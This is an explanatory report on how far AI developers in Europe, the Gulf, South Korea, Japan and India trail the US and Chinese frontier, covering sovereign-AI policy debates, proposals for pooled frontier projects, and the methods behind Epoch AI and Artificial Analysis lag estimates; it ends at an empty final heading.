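# How far AI developers in Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan and India trail the frontier, and what it means for two-power rivalry

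## The follower developers and the terms used to compare them

General-purpose AI models can write, translate, reason and produce code across many subjects. A handful of American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable ones. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. That average predates Kimi K3, a strong model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind the best American models, with a median guess of six.

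The third tier, after the United States and China, consists of developers based elsewhere that train their own general-purpose models or adapt other people's. Their governments often back them in the name of sovereign AI, a state's effort to control the models, computing power or data that its use of AI depends on. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a sovereign AI strategy more loosely, as one that lets a country influence, develop and deploy the technology in line with its national interests.

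The worry behind such strategies became concrete in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, concluded from the order that access to the best models is a privilege the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies.

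The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached at a given date. A lag is the time between a frontier model reaching some level of capability and a follower's model reaching the same level. If an American model reaches a given level in January and a French model reaches it in October, the lag is nine months, even if American models have improved further by then.

Such measurements often use two scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII) is also a composite, but its component tests change with each version, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Months are also an imperfect unit, because the pace of progress can change. Thezvi thought that China's gap had shrunk in months, but that each month brought more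 progress than before.

### Who is in the third tier

| Region | Main developers | Type of organisation | Weights released for download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | Company | Yes, with a limit on selling model hosting for the newest model |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | Companies leading state-funded consortia | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon models) | State research institute | Yes |
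| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | State-owned company | Some models |
| Japan | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten | Companies | Some models |
| India | Sarvam | Company with government support | Some models |

The third column shows who has to pay for each developer's next model. Mistral depends on keeping its investors and customers. Chatham House notes that HUMAIN belongs to the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The Technology Innovation Institute is an arm of the Abu Dhabi government.

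South Korea is developing its models through a contest. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five consortia to build models from scratch, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. All five had proposed terms that would let other companies use their models commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). That December, The Korea Times (2025) reported that the government had contributed around 200 billion won ($136 million).

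By the following August four teams were still competing, including a late entrant, the startup Motif Technologies. All four had put models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models (Kim and Yoon, 2026). On 18 August 2026 the ministry kept three teams and dropped Motif. Lee (2026) noted in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that Motif had done well on global benchmarks, so the state-backed teams are not necessarily the ones with the strongest Korean models.

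The developers in the table have different aims. Sarvam trains on Indian languages for use in health and education, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's aim as relevance in deployment rather than parity at the frontier. The Falcon models are focused on Arabic, regional uses and running on small devices, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. In Japan, Preferred Networks sells versions of its PLaMo model to finance, healthcare and manufacturing, and Rakuten tunes its models for Japanese speakers. A single capability score measures all of these developers against a target that some never set themselves, so a long lag does not always mean that a developer tried to catch up and failed. The score still has some use, because a hospital in Chennai may prefer an American model if it is much better.

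Some developers only partly fit the group. Cohere in Toronto builds models that companies run privately, and its deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha gives it a foothold in Europe. Switzerland has Apertus, a public model.

### How developers build and share models

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that change during training. *Pre-training* is the first and most expensive stage. The developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts well what comes next. The result is a general base model. For example, Mistral trained Large 4, its model of roughly one trillion parameters, from scratch on European infrastructure.

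*Post-training* covers the later stages of training, which turn the base model into one that follows instructions, writes working code or handles a particular language. Mistral previewed Large 4 in early October 2026, then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the model for good results. By Mistral's own figures, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%.

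A gain of that size in three weeks is a reason to read league tables with care. Post-training can quickly lift a score on the tasks it targets, and the base model beneath may be weaker than the score suggests. Thezvi judged that Kimi K3 was nearer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can adapt an existing model to its own language for single-digit millions of dollars, while a training programme for a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions. A national model may therefore contain very little national pre-training, which is why the definition of the third tier includes the words "train or adapt".

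Developers can adapt somebody else's model if it has *open weights*, which means that anyone can download its parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them, within the terms of the licence. Mistral posted the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, and companies can use the model for free unless they sell hosting of it, as the German site KIberblick explained in *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

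Open weights alone do not make a model fully open. Mistral released an earlier model, Large 3, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the model's entry in the European Open Source AI Index, *Mistral Large 3*, records no information on the pre-training data. Outsiders can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it. Apertus is the exception among these models. Chatham House calls it fully open, and its makers designed it for outside audit.

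*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can be ordinary practice within a single firm. SK Telecom (2025), for example, presents A.X K1, its 519-billion-parameter model, as a "teacher" for smaller and more specialised ones. Distillation can also be a way of taking a rival's work. Axios reported that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. In both cases, a distilled model's score partly reflects the teacher, and a follower that depends on distillation needs a stronger model to exist first.

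*Orchestration* uses existing models without changing them. A controlling system splits a task into parts, sends them to several models and combines the results. Tokyo's Sakana AI, a company of former Google researchers, sells such a system called Fugu Ultra. Axios reports the company's claim that Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos, one of the strongest American models, while treating the American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. It is hard to say whether such a result should be credited to Japan or to the laboratories whose models the system uses. The question matters because, as the June 2026 directive shows, a state can cut off access to those models.

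*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run models. One measure of it is the number of chips. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia processors for Large 4, according to KIberblick, and South Korea's ministry is to provide 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to its three remaining teams, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Government* (2026). The other measure is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which is so large that people write it as a power of ten.

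### What counts as a middle power

The third tier consists of AI developers in Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan and India. The states behind them are called middle powers, a term from international relations. Scholars have never agreed on a definition. Some define the term by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies or how a state describes itself.

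Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, set most of this aside and define the group by position in the AI economy. Their AI middle powers host no frontier developer, so they cannot regulate models at the point of creation. But each has some control over how companies deploy models there, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. An older usage covered only the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. The new definition also includes Kenya and Nigeria, which have no developer in the table above but are drafting demanding AI laws.

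Under the definition's numerical test, a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Schwab and colleagues take this threshold from California's Senate Bill 53. They treat France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models, but with estimated compute below the threshold.

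The threshold is a crude measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, was trained with 5 × 10²⁶, which is well above it. Yet GPT-5 has the higher ECI score, 150 against about 147. Both compute estimates are labelled "speculative", but the comparison still shows that the threshold sorts countries by the size of their largest training runs, and only roughly by how good their models are.

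Chatham House defines middle powers differently, as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in the AI race but still aim to influence how AI is developed, deployed and governed. This definition assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether these countries can compete, because any that caught up would no longer be middle powers. Schwab and colleagues instead describe where a state stands on a certain date and leave open where it may stand later.

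Britain is hard to classify under either definition. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI's data list those models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. A test based on the location of a developer's headquarters, read literally, might make Britain a frontier host. Schwab and colleagues nonetheless include it among their twenty jurisdictions. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise count only the United States and China as producers of frontier models, and every other state as dependent on them to some degree. One reason not to count Britain as a frontier host is that Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company.

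Ownership is probably a better guide than location to who will have access. If Washington ordered Google to withhold Gemini from foreigners, the laboratory's location in Britain would do little to help British users. The case for using location still has some merit, because the researchers live in Britain and British law applies to them and their premises. Neither Japan nor India has comparable legal authority over any frontier laboratory.

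### Gains, rivals and third parties

Much argument about AI and world politics concerns relative gains, meaning what a state gets from a deal compared with what others get, rather than its absolute gain. Suppose two rival states could agree to share research on computer chips, which would make the first a little richer and the second a lot richer. The first state would sign if it looked only at its absolute gain. But it refuses, even though both governments know the deal would leave them better off, because it fears that its rival will turn the larger share into economic or military strength and later use it against the first state.

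The example has only two states, as do many arguments about the United States and China. Bipolar reasoning means treating two states as the only ones whose gains matter to each other. This simplification is reasonable if everyone else is too far behind to affect the outcome, but poor if a developer in Paris, Seoul or Abu Dhabi can supply what one of the two withholds or profit while they hold each other back.

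How much the two-power simplification misleads depends on three questions about the third tier. How far do its developers lag the frontier, on the newest figures and a common scale? Do open weights make up for the lags by letting a country run and adapt a strong model that it could not have trained? And does the existence of a third tier, however far behind it is, change the conclusions reached by considering only two powers?

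## The main views on whether follower countries can keep up

The debate over the third tier is largely about what governments should spend money on. South Korea's science ministry and Mistral want to build models at home. Others would rather run models built elsewhere, negotiate with American laboratories for access, or pool many states' money in one project. These preferences reflect different estimates of how hard it is to keep up, and several of the people involved revised their estimates during 2026.

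### Building at home

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that Europe should build AI itself in "Build or surrender", an essay of 15 October 2026. He was responding to the view that Europe should concentrate on using AI and leave the best models to others, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, calls the more popular position in EU politics.

Mensch thinks Europe made the same mistake in the internet era, when it built applications. Its companies now pay American cloud and software suppliers more than €260 billion a year, according to a Chinese commentary on the essay, Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026). That is more than the EU's annual budget. Dependence on AI could be worse, because a model's owner can raise its price, restrict its uses or withdraw it, whereas nobody owns the open protocols the internet runs on. Open weights remove part of the danger, but somebody else still decides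 what the next version can do and what its licence allows. A frontier laboratory also gives researchers a reason to stay and start-ups somewhere to hire from. Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe keeps a meaningful share of the value AI creates, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

Mensch's company sells what he recommends, but Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees with him. "We need our own models," he said (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

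Mistral claims that efficiency can bring it close enough to the frontier. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, said that the company trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, also reports his argument that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare want business continuity above all, and that nobody can cut off a model whose weights are already public. Stock doubts that Chinese open models offer the same assurance, because Beijing might restrict their export and somebody could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. However, Nolan (2026) pointed out in August, in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, that Mistral itself still relies on American technology.

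South Korea's government puts more weight on security. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, expects states to tighten control over frontier models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons". He also thinks China could eventually stop giving away its models, according to Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. If the United States and China both restrict their models, a country without its own has no other supplier.

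South Korea has changed its target for how close to the frontier it needs to be. Its national contest originally aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In October 2026 the ministry announced a separate frontier project, to start in 2027. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity and will require companies to match it. The project aims to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is a lower bar than the American frontier. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister, said the companies in the contest had told the ministry that a contest would not get them to the frontier and that they wanted pooled resources (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

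The original contest continues, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. Bae defends this by arguing that, given cost, speed and security, industry often needs a model suited to the job rather than a giant one. So the ministry makes two separate claims, that the country needs something near the frontier for security and that cheaper domestic models will serve most of the economy. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the two programmes can coexist. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), he says that if the frontier project works, companies and public bodies will use its model and have little reason to use the other. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University raised the more basic problem that the frontier will have moved by next year.

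### Borrowing and adapting

Woodward and Rogoyski think that most states are asking for the wrong kind of sovereignty. They ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the technology, and at what cost, rather than whether it simply has sovereignty or lacks it. A government that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre controls *inference*, the running of a trained model to answer requests. It decides who may use the model and where the data goes, and no foreign government can switch the model off, but it has no say over how good the next model will be.

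Woodward and Rogoyski consider control of inference, deployment, data and governance to be within reach, but not training models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. A government that could only just afford one frontier model would need four to twelve times as much money two years later. They therefore recommend a layered strategy in which states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own machines, keep open-weight models as a hedge, pool capability with their neighbours and train people. States should also fix their ordinary computer security, since basic failings such as unpatched systems still explain most successful intrusions. A country without the best model can therefore still do a good deal to protect itself.

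The economic case for borrowing is that competition holds prices down. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares the $25 that Anthropic charged for a million tokens (fragments of text) of output from Claude Opus 4.6 with the $1.15 charged for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5. With cheap substitutes available, a frontier laboratory cannot charge close to what its model is worth to the customer, so most of the gain goes to users, wherever they live. For example, one of Mistral's customers replaced the company's models with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, ran them on European servers and halved its costs, according to Huxiu.

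Several prominent Europeans have reached similar conclusions. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing frontier technology itself. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and would build applications on models bought from elsewhere. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Dean Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

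These people do not all want to borrow the same thing. Junestrand's plan relies on suppliers who can withdraw their models, as Washington made Anthropic do in June. A country that runs open-weight models at home avoids that risk but has to wait for somebody to release the next good one. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge this difficulty and call the open-weight hedge both more capable and more politically exposed than people assume. They also cite Galileo, a precedent that supports the builders' case. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because it could never fully trust that GPS would stay on in a crisis.

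### Leicht's permanent periphery

Leicht also wrote the fullest argument that the gap is structural, *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. He explicitly assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that power goes to whoever deploys the best AI. From this, he concludes that people outside the United States have the most to fear, because the American government can tax, regulate or slow down the laboratories. Governments such as Portugal's or Indonesia's must cope with the same disruption without any laboratories to tax.

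Follower countries may not get access to the best American models. Leicht gives several reasons why American companies and officials might favour some customers over others. Foreign customers might distil or misuse the models, and there may not be enough computing power to serve everybody. On 13 May, a month before the June order, he predicted "scarce and selective" access in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. His main example was Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a short list of organisations early access to its Mythos model. The first list contained no foreign company or government, so by late May a few American firms had a two-month head start.

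Leicht argues that even a two-month lag can matter in activities where how good an AI must be depends on what rivals have. A bank defending its network needs AI that can match the attacker's, and a trading firm needs to beat other trading firms. An older model can become useless in such contests once rivals have better ones. He is more cautious about research and development. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that a few months' lead on a new material may hardly matter while a product takes two years to leave the factory. The lead starts to compound only if automation makes the whole cycle of design, production and testing much faster.

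Some expect the gap to widen because followers have kept up by learning from the leaders' newest models. Followers can see what these models do, which shows them what to aim for, and can often train on their outputs. They lose both advantages if laboratories keep their strongest models for internal use. Meanwhile, the leaders use those models to develop the next generation and reinvest their revenue in more compute. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its Fable model for research on building frontier models. He therefore sees no reason to assume that a past lag of a few months will stay constant.

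He thinks national self-sufficiency is a trap. If a government makes its agencies buy domestic models and then presses companies to do the same, those companies will have worse AI than their foreign competitors, and their products will be harder to sell. The government will then protect them too, and protection will spread from AI to the rest of the economy. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered young industries and successfully reopened, but they were growing faster than the outside world. Ageing countries sheltering from an American AI boom would be growing more slowly, so every year of protection would make reopening more painful. People there might still live better than they do in 2026, but their country would have less and less that anybody powerful needed.

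Like Leicht, Bae expects the gap between countries with and without frontier AI to grow. Bae concludes that South Korea must build a frontier model, whereas Leicht wants middle powers to trade for access. In Leicht's view, they could offer American laboratories sites, electricity and political tolerance for data centres, and in return get the same commercial models as American customers at the same time. He also thinks they should invest in things that AI developers will need, such as chipmaking equipment and advanced factories.

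Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that the laboratories would be helpless if Washington ordered them to break such a deal. Leicht replied that the deal insures against the narrower danger that American firms get a model and foreign ones do not. A laboratory with data centres and contracts abroad would then have a reason to lobby for an exemption. The deal would not have prevented the June shutdown, which also affected Americans.

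### Pooling

Several countries might be able to pay for a frontier model together even if one could not alone. The most detailed proposal for doing this is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Charles Martinet led the drafting, and the 29 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. The *Blueprint* argues that what it calls "bridge powers" must choose between depending on American or Chinese systems, which exposes them to cut-offs and bad terms, and holding back, which leaves them behind economically and militarily.

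They reason that each country can pay for its own use of a model, because the cost of running it rises with the number of users. Training costs about the same whether ten million people use the result or five hundred million, so it makes sense to share that cost. Abecassis and colleagues projected in November 2025 that the largest single training run would cost about $6.6 billion by 2028. They would pool public supercomputers and planned European data centres, and share the cost of expert-labelled data. They take Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as examples to follow. An earlier proposal from the Public AI Network was titled *An Airbus for AI*.

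They also expect to attract researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is broad, since it includes anyone born elsewhere who now works in California, and the plan depends on persuading many of them to leave.

Just after the June shutdown, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that a more extreme version would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on chips and data centres. He allows $65 billion for staff, because a new laboratory would have to pay in cash what American ones pay in shares, and $80 billion for what he calls bribes, to keep voters' support. The EU, Canada and Australia would be the likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since each could hope for a better deal by negotiating with Washington alone.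 To stop the United States from blocking chip sales, the members would need to threaten to withhold the Dutch lithography machines, and perhaps the Asian memory chips, on which American AI depends.

Leicht and the *Blueprint*'s signatories disagree about whether the project would be worthwhile if it fell short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues say that even a model behind the frontier would leave members with infrastructure, trained people and more influence over global rules, though they concede that only a competitive model would properly reduce dependence. Leicht thinks a model that just missed the frontier would be worth little. If the United States withholds its best models, he argues, followers will not be able to see what to imitate, and having the next-best model will not protect anyone. Buying American models is cheaper if they stay on sale. He grants that follower models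 have smaller uses, such as work on confidential data, and would encourage private efforts to build them.

He told 80,000 Hours that he was not yet convinced by the project, preferred to try data-centre deals first and expected governments to refuse the money. He guessed that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. guywj's reply, *The Future's Not Set*, praised the essay and warned that such a price could become an excuse for doing nothing.

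Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes a narrower joint effort. It accepts that no coalition can match American spending, and that scattered national projects in the low billions are too small to change much. It therefore recommends spending the money on critical and regulated uses, where jurisdiction, security and reliability matter more than cost, and where members would not have to win a general race.

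### Whether the third tier matters to the rivalry

A separate dispute is whether follower countries affect the United States and China at all. A follower might be very useful to its own citizens and still make no difference to either power. The events of June lend this view some support. In Leicht's reading, Washington was settling a domestic cybersecurity matter and did not seriously consider what the shutdown would do to its allies. Abecassis and colleagues also use an estimate that the United States held about 75 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025 and China 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries.

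But Leicht does not think the two powers can safely ignore everybody else. In *The Awareness Gap*, he recalls that Roman leaders paid little attention when the Goths devastated the eastern provinces in the fourth century, and noticed how much they had depended on those provinces only when the recruits and goods stopped arriving. In his interview, he describes a more direct effect. If a European developer released open models that stayed four months behind the American frontier, American companies would have four months to sell each advance before a free substitute appeared, and American security agencies would have the same four months to prepare for everybody else, including China, having it.

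A country can also affect the rivalry without training any model, by choosing whom to supply. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes that middle powers first preserve as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to secure a commitment that any superintelligent AI will refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. If the United States denies them frontier models and China offers some, the essay argues that they would have no reason to keep sending AI chips to the United States or supporting it diplomatically. The strength of this threat depends on what China offers, but it makes American policy towards allies part of the contest with China.

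### The points on which the disagreement turns

Five disagreements run through these arguments.

- How long is the lag? Mistral and Seoul need it to be short, at least for security work. A lag of a year would damage their case much more than it would damage the case for ordinary business models.
- Whose capability does a score measure? Advocates of building at home want a country to be able to train the next model itself, so a good result from somebody else's adapted model does not help them much. For advocates of borrowing, it is as good as any other.
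- Will developers keep releasing strong open weights? Borrowing depends on it. Bae, Leicht, Woodward and Rogoyski, and Abecassis and colleagues recommend quite different policies, yet all of them see a risk that governments or companies will close the supply.
- Does compute decide the outcome? Stock points to a small cluster in France. Leicht thinks a serious attempt needs about as much compute as a major American laboratory has scheduled, and that automated research will make the advantage grow.
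- How many states count when governments compare their gains? A third tier changes little between Washington and Beijing if each cares only about the other's.

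## How a lag in months is calculated

In spring 2026, the best open-weight models were four, six or seven months behind the best closed ones, depending only on how the gap in their Epoch AI scores is converted into months. If Leicht is right that two months can matter to a bank defending its network, readers need to know which calculation produced a given figure.

### How the two indexes are built

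Models rarely take the same tests. A model from 2023 has results on benchmarks that newer models find trivial, and a model from 2026 has results on benchmarks that did not exist three years earlier. The ECI gets round this with a method close to item response theory, which comes from educational testing and allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, on which each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

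expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own capability. The slope describes how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

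Epoch uses all its results to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together. It makes no assumptions about how a model's capability relates to its release date, developer or compute. The calculation gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability, and Epoch publishes the mean as the ECI, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, because a test that a model nearly always passes or fails is little help in measuring its capability.

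The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only the distance between two scores is meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

The AAII is simpler. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, gives each model the same tests and takes a weighted average of the scores. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. FrontierCode 2.0, which tests how well models make changes to real open-source software, counts for 15%. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, counts for 10%.

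AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, counts for another 15%. It produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get the fraction of available marks. When version 5 launched, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1,812, which gives it about 66% of the marks.

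The AAII tests models under the same conditions, so it is good for comparing current models. It is much worse for comparing models over time, because the tests change often. At least nine versions of the index were in use at some point between June and November 2026.

### Three ways to turn scores into months

- Backward lag = D − T. D is the follower model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which a frontier model had reached the same score.
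- Forward lag = M − R. R is the release date of a particular frontier model, and M is the date on which a follower first matches it.
- Slope lag = 12 × score gap ÷ the frontier's yearly gain in points. It converts a gap in points into months without looking for a matching model.

Mistral Medium 3.5, released on 28 April 2026, has an ECI of 142.5 in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September. The first frontier model to reach that level was OpenAI's o1, with 142.7, on 17 December 2024, so the backward lag is 16 months. When Mistral released its model, the frontier stood at 161.7, a gap of 19.2 points, and had been rising by 14 points a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a slope lag of 16.5 months.

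Epoch AI used a different rule to compare the United States with China. It counted from the last day on which the leading American model was no better than the follower, and treated scores within one point as equal. That rule cuts Mistral's lag from 16 months to 13, because the count starts at the end of March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1, instead of when a model first reached that level of capability.

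The measurement date also matters. A follower's lag drops on the day it releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Measuring only on release days therefore understates followers' usual lag. With 1 September in place of D, the D − T method puts Mistral Medium 3.5 more than 20 months behind.

Forward lags instead measure how long a particular advance stays exclusive. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has an ECI of 147.1. The first Chinese model to pass it was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, so the forward lag was nine months. No French model in Epoch's data had matched o3 by September 2026, so the French lag was still open after 16 months. An average that leaves out open lags will be too short, because the longest lags are the most likely to still be open.

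Slope lags don't need a match, but they assume that the frontier advances steadily. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year covers reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from September 2024 onwards. Earlier models gained 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points therefore equals a lag of about 7 months at the recent pace and 16 months at the older one. In a separate analysis, Epoch dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that progress became 90% faster.

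### Why an 8-point gap can be four months or seven

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It found an average gap of 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and reported an average lag of four months. But at 14 points a year, 8 points corresponds to 6.9 months, and the interval runs from 6 months to more than 9.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as plausibly matching an earlier frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, a rule that favors the follower. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

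Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the end of May, shows how much uncertainty in scores can change the lag. It scored 151.6 in Epoch's May data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so on central estimates Kimi was 6.3 months behind on 28 May. But the scores are close enough that Kimi might have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro, and perhaps as good as GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2. If Kimi matched both, the lag is measured from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic released better models, and falls to 3.7 months.

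The remaining month arises partly because Epoch counts from when a frontier model lost the lead, which shortens lags a little, and partly because the published figures are rounded. The frontier also moves in jumps, so gaps of the same number of points can take different amounts of time to cover. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

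The four-month figure is therefore the age of the newest frontier level that open models may plausibly have reached. The seven-month figure, based on the slope, is how long the frontier takes, at its average recent pace, to improve by the amount that open models trail it. The slope figure is better for comparing countries, provided that the frontier's pace has been steady. The lenient rule behind the four-month figure makes the lag of poorly tested models look shorter, because a model with a less certain score can more easily win 5% of the recalculations.

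### Uncertain and missing scores

The 90% interval for Mistral Medium 3.5's score runs from 139.7 to 145.3. If the true score is at the top of that range, the model's backward lag is 12 months rather than 16. If it is at the bottom, the lag is still 16 months, because the frontier jumped from 136.6 to 142.7 when OpenAI released o1. Kimi K3's interval gives a lag of three to seven months.

Some intervals are much wider. Epoch puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max between 140.5 and 157.8, and the frontier took well over a year to rise from the lower figure to the higher one.

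Third-tier models often have no score. Epoch's May data list a Mistral Medium model from August 2025 without an ECI, and its September data contain no model from South Korea, Japan or India. These gaps probably reflect who tests models more than how good the models are. Outside testers evaluate American and Chinese releases immediately, while a Korean model may never collect four usable results.

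A model's score also depends on how much computing it may use to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 of the AAII at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. League tables usually show the score at the highest setting. Higher effort does not explain the whole gap with Mistral, because Claude scores 35 at its lowest setting for about $1 per task, while Mistral Large 4 scores 26 for about $2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page.

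### Public tests, private tests and tuning

Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, and adjust a model until it does well on them. This is hard to do with private tests, because their questions or answers are kept secret. One study of open models put their lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate of four months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

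At first sight the AAII confirms this. Private tests made up 45% of version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis, and 60% of version 5. Between the two versions, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. (That model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counted as open although Moonshot had not yet released the weights.)

But the gap in version 5 was widest on two public tests. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi scored 37% and the leader 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of research tasks done through a command line, Kimi scored 34% and the leader 63%. On FrontierCode, which is private, the leader was only 18 points ahead of the best open model. Secret questions therefore cannot explain all of the change. Harder and newer tasks also seem to favour the leading laboratories, perhaps because other developers have had less time to prepare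 for them.

Kimi did best of all the models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. Mistral reported a gain of 13 percentage points on this test between the preview of Large 4 and the finished model. On version 5.0.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis gives the preview 25 and the finished model 26. Terminal-Bench counts for a tenth of the index, so 13 extra points there would add 1.3 to the total, enough to account for the whole improvement. The better command-line skills may be real, but anyone who looked only at Terminal-Bench would think Mistral had closed much more of the gap than it had.

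### What the tests leave out

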